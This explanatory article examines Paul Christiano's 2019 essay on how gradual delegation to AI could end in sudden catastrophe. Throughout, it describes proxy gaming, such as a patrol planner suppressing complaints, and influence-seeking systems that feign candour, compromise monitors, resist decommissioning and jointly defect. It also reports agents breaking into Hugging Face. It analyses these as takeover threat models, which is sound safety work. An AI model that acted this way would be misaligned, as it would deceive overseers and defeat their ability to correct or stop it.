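# Correlated automation failure: does gradual delegation to AI end in a sudden collapse?

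## The 2019 essay and the world it describes

A correlated automation failure is a hypothetical disaster in which many automated systems fail, or turn against the people who run them, at around the same time and for connected reasons. The term belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their makers intend. Paul Christiano, an American alignment researcher then at OpenAI, used it in March 2019 in a short online essay, *What failure looks like*. He has since founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, headed safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute and, in September 2026, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

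The essay describes a society that hands its work to machine-learning systems, which are programs that people train on data and scores instead of writing rule by rule. In Part I, people slowly lose their say over events because the systems pursue what people can measure and drift away from what people want. Part II adds systems that act to gain power for themselves, and ends in a sudden collapse. Christiano was describing what happens if nobody solves "intent alignment", the problem of building AI that tries to do what its operators want. In the discussion under the essay, he wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe.

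### The picture Christiano was answering

Christiano begins with the stereotype of a powerful, malicious AI that catches its creators off guard and quickly gains a decisive advantage over the rest of humanity. He thought failure would probably not look like that. Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, had described the same story as "the classic takeover". In it, one AI becomes better at designing AI than its programmers are and uses that skill to improve itself repeatedly, a process called an intelligence explosion. It then escapes to the internet, gathers resources in secret, and strikes.

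The story owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom says an AI has a decisive strategic advantage when its lead in technology and other resources is large enough for complete world domination. While it is weak, a badly aligned AI that understands its position behaves well, because misbehaviour would get it shut down or retrained. It stops behaving well once it is strong enough to win, a change Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. Good behaviour under supervision is therefore poor evidence of what the system will do later. Christiano keeps this inference but doesn't assume a single dominant AI.

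Whether one system could pull so far ahead depends on takeoff speed, the pace at which AI goes from roughly human ability to something far beyond it. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the gradualist side of this debate to the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. Hanson expected AI to begin as uploaded human brains. That looked less likely as machine learning advanced faster than brain uploading, and Christiano took over as the leading gradualist with a 2018 post. The post defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. At 3% annual growth, the economy takes about 23 years to double, so even a "slow" takeoff would be extremely fast.

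He argued that a crude version of a thing is easier to build than a good one, and that a crude version of a very powerful AI would have almost as big an impact as a good one. The world should therefore change enormously before the most powerful systems arrive. He considered nuclear weapons the biggest exception to this pattern. The best case he could find for a fast takeoff was the gap between chimpanzees and humans, where a modest biological difference produced an immense difference in power. He thought the analogy was weak because evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas developers select AI systems for usefulness.

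*What failure looks like* relies on this view because it assumes that AI has spread widely before things go wrong. Christiano acknowledged this, writing that with a fast enough takeoff, his expectations would move closer to the caricature and the same basic problems would occur inside one AI lab.

That caveat matters more now. In a November 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down, and the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer to 10% than to 1%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him naming the automation of AI research as his main short-term worry. In the takeover scenario, as Häggström (2026) summarises it in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, a swarm of rogue agents takes control of the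 company that made it, copies itself out, seizes the infrastructure that runs on the internet and overthrows the US government. This is much closer to the lab-bound version than to the 2019 essay's main scenario.

Other researchers still disagree about how fast AI will advance. In a conversation that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The 2019 essay's scenario requires years of broad deployment, which are still the more likely course under Erdil's estimates but may hardly begin under Kokotajlo's.

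The slower picture was not new in 2019 either, and Christiano wrote that none of the essay's concerns were novel. Sotala had sketched "the gradual takeover" alongside the classic one. In it, corporations, governments and individuals voluntarily hand functions to narrow AI systems, upgrades give some of these systems general intelligence, and the systems gradually come to make all the decisions. People know this is risky, but by then they have built a great deal around the systems, which are profitable and good at supplying what people like. Sotala also pointed out that an AI could run a company while officially only advising it, because if its advice had never been wrong, no manager would want to risk their job by going against it.

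In the sketch, Sotala explains why people would delegate but says less about why AI systems that serve people so well would drift away from what those people want. Christiano explains this drift in Part I of his essay.

### Part I: getting what you can measure

In Christiano's first example, you want Bob to vote for Alice. You can try many kinds of persuasion and do more of what works, or build a good model of Bob and search for actions that will lead him to vote for her. But if you want to help Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice, trial and error fails, because you won't soon find out whether your help was any good. You have to understand the question and why a given piece of help would serve him.

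Trial and error needs a score that arrives quickly. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so it speeds up work on goals that have such a score and does much less for other goals. Christiano lists several measurable proxies and the goals people care about that they stand in for: reported crimes for actual crimes, reported life satisfaction for a good life, and wealth on paper for real control over resources.

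Policing, one of Christiano's own examples, shows how a proxy can diverge from a goal. A city wants safe streets, but prevented burglaries leave no reports to count, so it judges its automated patrol planner by the number of complaints and by how safe residents say they feel. At first, the planner searches thousands of schedules and finds ones that put officers where trouble starts, so burglaries and complaints both fall. Once the easy improvements run out, the planner keeps searching for ways to improve its score. Complaints also fall when the complaint form gets longer, when officers discourage witnesses, and when news of police failures never reaches the public. The planner needs no purpose beyond its score to arrive at these methods. Christiano expects law enforcement to end up creating a false sense of security by hiding its failures and by coercing and manipulating citizens. He similarly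 expects corporations to end up manipulating customers and capturing regulators for profit, and legislation to end up only appearing to solve problems.

The general pattern has a name, Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern supplied the popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind it, following a 2018 paper by Manheim and Garrabrant:

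- *Regressional*: the proxy tracks the goal imperfectly, so the police district with the best figures is partly just lucky.
- *Extremal*: the link between complaints and crime held for ordinary patrol plans and breaks for extreme ones.
- *Causal*: pushing on the proxy leaves the goal where it was, as when a city removes its complaint boxes.
- *Adversarial*: someone else exploits the proxy, such as a precinct commander with a promotion at stake.

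The extremal mechanism matters most for whether delegation ends in a sudden collapse. Under this mechanism, according to *Embedded Agency*, a system's behaviour can change sharply as it scales up, often with little or no warning.

The damage a proxy does depends on how its errors are distributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the measure M as the true goal G plus a discrepancy ξ, and examine G among the options that score highest on M. If the discrepancy follows a bell curve, M loses its value as a guide to G, but extremely slowly. If it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, very large discrepancies are more common, and past a certain point selecting more strongly for high M makes G worse.

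The shape of the errors greatly affects how selective the city can be. Suppose the complaint score and real safety have a correlation of 0.99 across all possible patrol plans. With bell-curve errors, their formula implies that the city can select as narrowly as the best plan in roughly 50 billion before the score stops helping. With thick-tailed errors, they find that choosing more narrowly than the top 14% can be counterproductive, and at a correlation of 0.9 the limit is the top 49%. A search that keeps the best of a million plans chooses the top 0.0001%. The result can be worse if the largest errors occur where real safety is lowest, perhaps because the most abusive police forces are also the best at silencing complaints. Expected safety can then fall without limit.

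None of this proves that proxies must diverge from their goals. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), a follow-up that no longer assumes the discrepancy is independent of the goal, allows for a case in which the goal rises to its maximum along with the proxy and one in which it falls to its minimum. Christiano's claim that proxies will diverge from their goals over time is therefore a judgement that the options open to a powerful search include ways of quieting complaints that score far better on the proxy than policing does. This is easy to believe of a system that can act on the people who complain. The harmful form of Goodhart's law appeared even in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's very simple simulation of a recommender whose suggestions change its users' preferences.

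A city would notice some of this. One early reader of the essay, using the longer crime-report form as his example, was hopeful. He argued that people would quickly spot such tricks and developers would patch them many times before the system found one that nobody noticed. He expected the remaining mismatch to be no worse than that of modern capitalism. Christiano also writes that, for a while, people will recognise the problems, improve the proxies and impose ad hoc restrictions. But as the arrangement grows more complex, the repair work becomes too hard for human reasoning and is also done by trial and error, with its own easily measured objective. The city buys an auditing system to catch the planner's tricks but judges it by how satisfied the council is with its reports, so the same problem recurs with the auditor.

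Another commenter expected people to solve Part I by default, because they would use capable AI to improve their own reasoning. That would help a great deal if it happened, but Bob needed the same kind of help, and trial and error was bad at providing it. A third reader objected that an AI with general intelligence should be able to pursue hard-to-measure goals too. Christiano agreed that AI need not be biased towards easily measured goals. He was describing what he thought likely from the methods of the day, which try a bunch of things and do more of what works. Part I therefore depends on whether AI gets better at helping people think about as fast as it gets better at improving the metrics they track.

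If it does not, there may be no moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. In the city, complaints are down and survey scores are up. Christiano thought developers could probably keep systems from killing people outright, for instance by rewarding actions whose predicted video footage looks acceptable to human raters. He thought the footage would still look fine after the trouble had set in. People would in fact get richer for a while. Many would feel vaguely that something was off, and populist movements would push for reform without knowing where to push. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Educated observers could argue in good faith that the machines' goals were no worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials, since in the short run the process would resemble ordinary corporate lobbying. Christiano calls the result "going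 out with a whimper".

The word "gradual" can mislead here. When questioned in the comments, he said the whole period could seem pretty brief to an onlooker, because he expected catastrophically capable AI to arrive only shortly before an explosion in growth. He had focused on those last moments because people could still have done something then.

### Part II: systems that seek influence

Some patterns expand their own influence. Christiano's examples are organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Unless competition or deliberate effort holds such patterns back, they come to dominate the system around them. Influence here includes control of the military, which Christiano called a central example after a writer at Vox took the word to mean skill at swaying people.

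He worries that training will produce AI systems of this kind. Training generates huge numbers of candidate policies, or rules for choosing actions, and refines the ones that score well. Suppose the search reaches policies that understand the world in detail and can plan. In the city, one candidate might be an honest planner, which pursues safer streets and cuts complaints by making the streets safer. Another might be an empire-builder, which pursues control over the city's institutions. The empire-builder can work out that the city replaces planners whose complaints rise and gives more districts to planners whose complaints fall, so it cuts complaints too. Training selects only on the score, which is the same for both.

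One reader thought this was circular, since training rewards good scores, not influence itself. Christiano clarified with the example of a competent policy that wants paperclips in the very long run. It could reason that a good score now leads to paperclips later, and so get a good score, and training could then select it. Its long-run goal doesn't affect its score, so training leaves it unchanged.

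A commenter raised a more concrete difficulty, citing a well-known video of an AI playing a boat-racing game. Its reward was badly specified, so it circled collecting power-ups and never finished the race. The commenter asked why, if AI systems were inclined to impress their overseers to gain influence, the boat did not finish properly and fool everyone. Christiano replied that he was mainly worried about influence-seeking that arises inside a system through selection, and at the lowest level through chance, rather than about a system that is given a goal and discovers that influence serves it. On that view the boat is not a counterexample, but the argument is also left without an example. In 2019 the argument was that a search could find influence-seeking systems, and showing that it does find them requires evidence from real training.

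Christiano wrote that he did not know how often training would find influence-seeking policies rather than ones that simply do the job. He worried that it might happen often because a wide variety of goals could lead to influence-seeking, whereas the intended goal is a narrow target. He also saw that training changes successful policies step by step, so it might settle on roughly the right behaviour while influence-seeking was still too clumsy to earn a good score. But policies would eventually become sophisticated enough to seek influence effectively. If their grasp of the goal was still imperfect by then, a small step towards influence-seeking would raise the score just as well as a small step towards understanding the goal. One reader suggested that influence-seeking might need more computation than straightforward work, in which case pressure to save computing power would remove some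 of it. Overall, Christiano found it very plausible that influence-seeking would arise "by default". He thought it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if people made a concerted effort to prevent it.

If the city tries to screen out empire-builders by giving more districts only to planners that seem candid and cooperative, appearing so becomes the best way to get more districts. An empire-builder will work harder at the appearance than an honest planner has any reason to. Careless tests can make things worse, since whichever system games them most aggressively comes out ahead.

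Christiano calls the attempts to suppress such systems "immune systems", and he thinks they work only while the suppressor knows or understands something that the influence-seeker does not. Human inspectors lose that advantage once the planner can outthink them. The city then needs automated inspectors, which it also has to train by choosing the ones that score well on some measure of good inspecting. Like an influence-seeking planner, an influence-seeking inspector would score well, and a planner clever enough to outthink an inspector might compromise it.

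He thought all of this depended on some process trying out many patterns of sophisticated reasoning and keeping the successful ones, not on the details of modern machine learning. That process could be an algorithm that adjusts a neural network or a team of engineers who tinker with an automated company. He allowed that avoiding end-to-end training, in which one score shapes the entire system, might help, because people would understand more of the system's reasoning.

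Tests have a further limit that matters for both parts of the essay, which is that developers can test a system only under conditions they can arrange. A distribution shift is a change that puts a system in situations unlike those it trained on. For example, a planner trained on data from ten ordinary years has no data on a month-long blackout. El-Mhamdi and Hoang add that an algorithm powerful enough to alter its surroundings causes such shifts itself, so tests on a fixed set of data miss the problem. If the planner does something alarming in the blackout, its proxy may have stopped working under unfamiliar conditions, or the planner may have been seeking influence all along. Christiano wrote that no clean line divides these cases, but they need different repairs. A better measure of complaints would fix a broken proxy, while an influence-seeking planner would treat it as another test to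 pass.

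## What a correlated automation failure is

Christiano uses the phrase only once, in *What failure looks like*, to describe a point where "we could not recover from a correlated automation failure". By then, AI systems run much of society, some of them seek influence, and people have lived through a number of separate failures. For example, an automated corporation takes the money and runs, and a law enforcement system starts seizing resources and defends itself when its operators try to decommission it. People know in general terms that such things happen, but they can't tell how large the danger to society as a whole is.

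He doesn't define the term, and its words are vague. "Automation failure" could mean a program that stops working or one that works very well against its owner. "Correlated" means only that the failures tend to happen together. Being unable to recover isn't part of the meaning, since the sentence implies that people could have survived the same failure at an earlier date. By this point they depend more on the machines, though nothing has failed yet.

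The AI researcher Richard Ngo reread *What failure looks like* to find examples to quote and was disappointed. He commented that the passage on spreading failures gave him no idea what the systems would be doing or which shocks people could recover from, and he asked whether the AIs would need control of the military or of basic infrastructure. He lowered his confidence in the scenario. The passage is vague partly because Christiano describes three different things within a few paragraphs: a breakdown, a joint defection and a loss of command.

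### Three readings of the phrase

In a correlated automation failure, many automated systems malfunction in the same short period because conditions have moved outside those they trained on. For example, the city from Part I might have a month-long blackout. Its patrol planner learned to send officers where complaints come from. With the phones dead, no complaints arrive from the dark districts, so the planner treats those districts as safe and moves officers elsewhere. Robberies rise in the dark districts, and delivery drivers refuse to go in. The city's food-routing system has no data on districts that drivers avoid, and it starts cancelling orders. Nurses stay home to look for food, and the hospital's staffing system schedules replacements who aren't coming either. Each bad decision puts the next system in a situation further from its training. Christiano expects people to make matters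 worse, partly out of fear and partly because the ordinary incentives that keep them at work no longer apply.

A breakdown therefore needs systems that behave badly in unfamiliar conditions, a shock or a set of links that puts many of them in such conditions at once, and a population that relies on them. No system has to seek anything. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a recent version in which a group of interacting agents shifts into a harmful state after an outside shock or an internal collapse. The agents are hard to inspect, so the cause is hard to find and the breakdown lasts longer. The paper suggests that outside intervention, such as a mandatory security audit, may interrupt the process and return the agents to a stable state. That is a reasonable hope for machines that have only malfunctioned, because they don't resist repair.

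In a joint defection, many influence-seeking systems stop cooperating with people at about the same time because their incentives have changed, even if none of them malfunctions. Christiano argues that once people could not recover from a catastrophe, an influence-seeking system has more to gain from its position after the catastrophe than from continuing to "play nice" with existing institutions.

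He gives no numbers, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose the patrol planner is an empire-builder and expects 10 units of influence if it keeps cooperating. If it turns on the city, it ends up with 40 units if people can't recover and none if they can, because they remove it. Turning on the city gives it more expected influence once the chance that people can't recover exceeds 25%. While the city can still run its police by hand, that chance might be 5%, and the planner cooperates. After some years of automation it is 30%, and the planner turns on the city, though its goal and abilities haven't changed. Other empire-builders facing similar odds would reach their own thresholds at around the same time, so a slow rise in dependence could produce a fast change in behaviour.

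The invented case leaves out a circularity in Christiano's reasoning. The systems defect because people could not recover from a correlated failure, but their defection is itself the correlated failure. Each system's chance of success depends on what the others do, and whether enough of them would defect together is disputed separately. A joint defection requires influence-seeking systems that hold important positions, understand society well enough to judge whether people could recover, and have some reason to act in the same period. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack could provide that reason. Christiano expected the catastrophe to come during such a crisis, because recovery would first become impossible then and because the crisis would create the local shocks that set off the failure.

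The remaining reading, a loss of command, involves no visible disaster. People keep their formal authority over automated institutions, but the institutions no longer carry out their orders. Christiano's example is a military that ignores an order. The leaders panic and respond forcefully, but their response has to pass through the same institutions and may fail in the same way. In the city, the mayor decides to switch off the patrol planner, but the personnel system that should act on her instruction does nothing. She sends the police chief to do it by hand. He finds that his officers get their shifts, radio messages and building access from systems that the planner's allies run.

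Christiano presents this as another way to reach a "similar fate", not as an example of the correlated failure itself. It can happen without a shock, but it requires institutions that depend on automated systems to execute orders, leaders who have no separate means of enforcement, and enough systems whose aims conflict with the order. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes four ways control can fail: nobody sets goals; the loop of sensing, deciding and intervening breaks; the system lacks the capacity to reach its goals; or the goals of its subsystems diverge too far from those of the whole. The mayor has set a clear goal, but the goals of her subsystems diverge from it. In the blackout, the loop broke because a planner without phone calls could not sense crime.

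Loss of command may be gradual even if people discover it suddenly. When the mayor finds one afternoon that her orders have no effect, the systems may have been able to ignore her for years but had no reason to. People might also never discover the loss. Christiano mentions "bloodless revolutions" in which influence-seekers operate legally or by manipulation, and Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, wrote in the comments that she could easily imagine AI systems taking over mostly by persuasion, with physical force as an afterthought.

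The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines loss of control broadly enough to cover all of this, as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The report separates passive versions, in which people delegate important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, from active versions, in which the systems undermine human control. An ignored order could belong to either, since interacting automated procedures might lose the mayor's instruction without any of them working against her. Christiano distinguishes such cases by what happens next.

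### What remains afterwards

Christiano admits that the immediate consequences of the catastrophe he describes might look much like those of any complex, brittle system collapsing, or of an ordinary conflict, since many people would probably sympathise with the AIs. He thinks the key difference is that people would afterwards be left with powerful influence-seeking systems that they probably could not get rid of.

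*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) traces the theory of accidents in complex systems to Charles Perrow, who developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow argued that systems with both interactive complexity and tight coupling will have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent, which he called "normal" accidents. A system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators may not see or understand in time. It has tight coupling when a change in one part quickly changes many others. In 1966, at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for extra safety broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

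A breakdown closely resembles one of Perrow's accidents on the scale of a society. The main difference is how it starts. Perrow's accidents begin when independent failures happen to combine, whereas correlated failures are connected from the beginning by something such as a shared shock or similar training. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that applying Perrow to a particular AI deployment requires an account of the relevant interactions. Calling a society complex and tightly coupled is not enough. For the city, one would have to show that the delivery system uses data that the patrol planner affects.

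A joint defection differs from an accident in a more basic way, because the AI systems involved react to the repair, while the parts of a damaged reactor don't. Dulac and colleagues think Perrow was too pessimistic, because he considered only redundancy as a way to improve safety. Designers can also simplify a system or loosen its links. Air traffic control, for example, divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart that controllers have time to correct their mistakes. Designers can also prepare for accidents without foreseeing every cause, as shipbuilders do when they provide lifeboats. But lifeboats are useful because nothing on board is trying to keep the passengers off them. An influence-seeking AI system might well try to block the safeguards against its own failure, and it would have good reason to appear to be helping with the recovery.

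By Christiano's test, a breakdown alone is not the disaster he had in mind, however many people it kills. When the power returns, the city can retrain its planner or go back to drawing up patrol schedules on paper. Oddly, even a breakdown so destructive that people never rebuilt would not count, because it would leave no influence-seeking systems in charge. A breakdown becomes Christiano's disaster only if such systems were already in place and come out of it with more power. Wei Dai suggested in the comments that this could happen, for example, if people gave the systems more power in the hope that they would deal with the emergency.

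The test does not distinguish a joint defection from Bostrom's treacherous turn, since both leave hostile AI in control. Another commenter, Zack Davis, described Part II as the classic treacherous turn carried out piecemeal by different systems across society. A single AI that plans a treacherous turn has to become strong enough to defeat everyone else, and it can choose its own moment. No system in a joint defection has to be nearly that strong, because its chance comes from people's dependence on the systems and from the others acting at about the same time. The essay also has some systems misbehave early and in public, which a patient single AI would avoid. People in Christiano's world therefore have evidence that AI systems can turn on their operators, but they can't tell how many of the remaining ones would.

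### The Vox misreading

Dylan Matthews's 2019 summary of the essay for Vox shows how easy it is to mistake one reading for another. In his version, people rely on AI systems, the systems fail, and society breaks down on a massive scale. Afterwards, very persuasive machines still give advice that some people will follow. This version includes dependence, collapse and AI systems that outlast the collapse, so it at first seems to pass even Christiano's test.

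Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on AI risk, thought Vox had missed the point, and he blamed Christiano's phrasing for systematically misleading readers. As Shulman understood the scenario, any effective army is robotic by then, and the AI systems end up controlling it and taking what people own. Vox had treated influence as a social skill, not as broader power, including control of the military. Systems that seek this broader power come into conflict with people whenever conflict would gain them more of it.

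Christiano agreed that Vox had made the mistake and pointed out another. According to the article, a growing drive for influence would make an AI system worse at its intended task, which would raise the odds of a terrible failure. Christiano wrote that Part II "really is more like Terminator". His concern was instead that influence-seeking systems would eventually be in conflict with people, which would be bad for people if the systems were much more capable.

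If the danger is machines doing their jobs badly, more capable machines are safer because they cope better with the blackout, but if the danger is conflict, they are more dangerous. The empire-building planner does its job extremely well until the day it stops, so a company that measured safety by performance would rate it the safest. The Vox version is still a real risk and a fair account of a breakdown. Christiano's essay gives grounds for it, since the passage about systems that leave their training conditions and start failing does describe machines doing their jobs badly.

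Shulman and Christiano then disagreed about how to describe the ending. Christiano did not want to focus on the robot army. He expected failure soon after it became possible, before any army could defeat a united humanity, because humanity could lose in easier ways than a clean war. But he also worried that saying so would make unity and stability look like a solution when they only delay failure. Shulman replied that the AIs end up controlling the means of coercion either way, and that saying so helps readers understand the result. Christiano conceded that he had miscommunicated the end state and that "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. He still thought that the ignored military order, or a total collapse of society, was an accurate picture. The ignored order could thus be the first sign of the conflict, and the robot army could come later.

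### The argument in six premises

Christiano did not set out Part II as a formal argument. Written as one, with names for the steps, it runs as follows.

1. *Delegation.* People hand much of the running of society to many AI systems and judge those systems by proxies.
2. *Survival.* Some of the systems seek influence, and training and testing do not remove them.
3. *Recovery.* People come to depend on the systems so heavily that they could not regain control after a correlated failure. That degree of dependence is the point of no recovery.
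4. *No-warning.* People repair small failures so well that they never get a warning shot, meaning a failure serious enough to alarm them and small enough to recover from. Without one, they don't act before the point of no recovery.
5. *Correlation.* Enough of the systems have a common cause of failure: one fault, motive or event that could make many of them fail together.
6. *Spread.* A local shock sets off a cascade, in which each failure makes further failures more likely, or it gives the influence-seeking systems their chance.

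The argument's conclusion is that people lose control suddenly and for good. The gradual story, in which people lose control step by step as they delegate more, supports some premises more than others, so Part II has to add more for some than for others. The three readings also don't all need the same premises.

| Premise | In the gradual story? | Breakdown | Joint defection | Loss of command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
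| Delegation | Yes | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Survival | No | Needed only to meet Christiano's test | Needed | Needed |
| Recovery | In part | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| No-warning | In part | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Correlation | No | A shared fault or shock | A shared motive | A shared motive |
| Spread | No | Failures that spread | A shock as an opening | Not needed |

The gradual story already includes the delegation premise. It also partly supports the recovery premise, which concerns whether people could regain control after the machines had failed or turned on them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes one version of the story. AI systems begin with emails and administrative tasks, and people entrust more and more critical decisions to them. Eventually, switching them off would be as disruptive as switching off the power grid, and governments can't take them out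 of the military without endangering national security. People lose control through small decisions that each save time or money, with no dramatic coup, and end up on the edge of their own economy. But this account describes the harm of switching the machines off on purpose, which doesn't settle whether people could recover if they had to. A country might never choose to go a month without its automated food deliveries and still be able to get through the month.

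The gradual story in Part I also contains part of the no-warning premise, since people keep repairing bad proxies. In Part II, Christiano adds that if people do well at "nipping small failures in the bud", they may get no medium-sized warning shots at all, though the largest disaster could remain possible.

Survival, correlation and spread are additions to Part I. In principle, planners that optimize complaint figures and don't seek power could govern the city badly for a century while its statistics stayed excellent. Part I contains no shock, and no reason for the hospital's proxy to go wrong in the same week as the police's. It does include the claim that millions of systems pursuing simple goals would together oppose large-scale reform, but that shared tendency is a steady one.

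Christiano wrote that any precise vision of the catastrophe would necessarily be highly unlikely. His confidence rested on the more general claim that things would go badly if machine learning routinely produced influence-seekers and people could not select against them. His argument therefore depends least on the premise of spread. If that premise is false and the others hold, failures would stay local, and the first sign of trouble might be an order that nobody carries out.

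## When society could no longer recover

The recovery premise requires that, after a joint failure, recovery would take longer than people could last or would need something the failure had taken away. This can be true even if people don't depend on machines for everything. Either condition can develop over years when nothing seems to change.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the city's shops and warehouses would have enough food for 12 days if automated delivery routing stopped. Restarting deliveries by hand would take 2,400 person-days of work by people who know the routes and loading docks. When the city automates, it still has 600 such people, who could do the job in 4 days. Each year 15% of them retire or move away, and nobody trains replacements because there is no job to train them for. After six years 226 are left, and they would need nearly 11 days. After seven years 192 are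 left, and they would need 12.5 days, longer than the food would last.

The city lost fewer of these people in the seventh year than in the sixth, and the food arrived on time throughout. But some time in that year it lost the ability to feed itself during a failure. Good routing lets shops keep less in stock, and if the reserve had shrunk to 8 days, the city would have lost that ability in the fifth year.

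The evidence that skills lapse in this way is early. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), as summarised by the security company SOCRadar, cites studies in which people who had long relied on AI tools were worse at spotting errors once the tools were gone. In experiments with thousands of participants, people were also less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. These findings are about individuals checking work, whereas an industry that has forgotten a job might relearn it quickly in an emergency. My figure of 15% a year would be a guess for any real city.

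Fallbacks can also disappear while the skills survive. A city might close its dispatch office because nobody has called it for three years, and its shops might stop answering the phone because orders arrive by machine. Each decision saves money, but a retired dispatcher who still remembers every route then has nobody to call. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano found it hard to see how unaided people could withstand a cascade of failures without a large, deliberate and possibly very expensive effort to depend less on brittle machines. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in critical infrastructure, recommends similar precautions for high-risk or irreversible actions, including limiting the AI's authority, keeping its decisions reversible and preserving a human fallback. A sector that paid for these precautions every year could remain able to recover however much it automated.

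### What ordinary outages show

Software unrelated to AI has already made many computers fail at once. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Windows. By Microsoft's estimate it crashed about 8.5 million of them, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many were in airports, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. But many machines that had already crashed could not start up to receive the correction, so technicians had to restart them by hand and delete the file. The number of Windows machines reporting to CrowdStrike took ten days to return to about 99% of its usual level.

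Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while most other US airlines recovered much sooner. Delta said one of its crew-tracking programs could not process the number of changes the shutdown caused.

Amazon's cloud outage of October 2025 began when two automated processes that manage its address records interfered with each other. They left a major database service in northern Virginia with an empty record, so other programs could not find it. The automation could not repair the record, and engineers restored it by hand after a little over two and a half hours. By then a system that manages Amazon's rented servers had fallen too far behind to catch up, and Amazon had no established procedure for restoring it. Full recovery took about fourteen and a half hours. Nine days later, a faulty configuration change disrupted Microsoft's cloud for more than eight hours.

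Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had an outage on 18 November 2025. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and everything was back to normal after nearly six. Some customers who might have switched their sites away could not log in to do so, because the login page relied on a Cloudflare service that was also down.

CrowdStrike found the fault quickly, but recovery took about 185 times as long as withdrawing the update because people had to fix so many machines by hand. As with the city's deliveries, the time depended on how much manual work there was and how many people could do it. Cloudflare's login page is a small example of a worse problem, in which repairing a system requires using the part that has failed.

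All these companies recovered within days. Their engineers knew what a working system looked like, and the rest of the economy kept running, so the technicians still had food, fuel and telephones. A correlated automation failure would take some of that away. The outages are therefore decent evidence that people can recover from a joint failure when only one layer of technology breaks. They provide little evidence about recovery when several layers break at once, and none about software that resists repair.

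### Getting control back

Recovering from a joint defection would take more than restoring a service, because an influence-seeking system might put back files that people delete. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and people stopped them. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) gives an independent scientific panel's findings on the incident. The panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It found that stopping the agents in this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control agents, particularly as agents get better at finding loopholes and hiding their activity.

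By that definition, a city can get its service back and still have lost control. Suppose food deliveries stop during the blackout, and the mayor asks the patrol planner to get the trucks moving. The planner needs the police radio, the traffic lights and the power to give orders to drivers. The trucks run on the third day, to everyone's relief, but if the planner was seeking influence, it now has much more.

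The mayor could also have control without the service. She might be able to cut the power to every data centre in the city by lunchtime, but if the food runs out in 12 days and restarting manual deliveries takes 40, she will either leave the power on or have to restore it. The longer a manual restart takes, the more harm people would suffer in regaining control, even if the machines don't resist.

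*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls the extreme end of this permanent human disempowerment, in which people lose meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic means of restoring it, possibly while staying alive and prosperous. Delegation alone doesn't establish it, since people may still have effective decision rights, a replacement for the machines, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The mayor still has her decision rights on paper, but she has no replacement for the machines.

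### Christiano's 2023 claim

Christiano (2023) went further in a February talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, than he had in the essay. He imagined a world in which AI systems run warehouses, factories and data centres, write most code, make most trades, and would fight any war. Other AI systems do most of the monitoring, because there is too much for people to follow. He thought that if all the AI systems in that world wanted to disempower humanity, they would quite likely succeed.

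Christiano didn't regard this as the controversial part, because it was also true in his optimistic futures. An audience member asked whether the AIs take over in those futures too, and he said no. There is still a point at which AI systems acting together could take over, but people don't reach it until they have good grounds to think the systems wouldn't try, either because the worry has turned out to be mistaken or because people have fixed the problem.

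Christiano compared the workings of a data centre to those of an organism. Someone damages it, it somehow recovers, and he doesn't entirely understand how. Most people already live like this, trusting that somebody understands the warehouse their parcels come from. In October 2025, Amazon's engineers had no procedure for the system that kept failing, but they understood it well enough to try things until it recovered. In the world Christiano described, nobody is left who understands the systems even that well.

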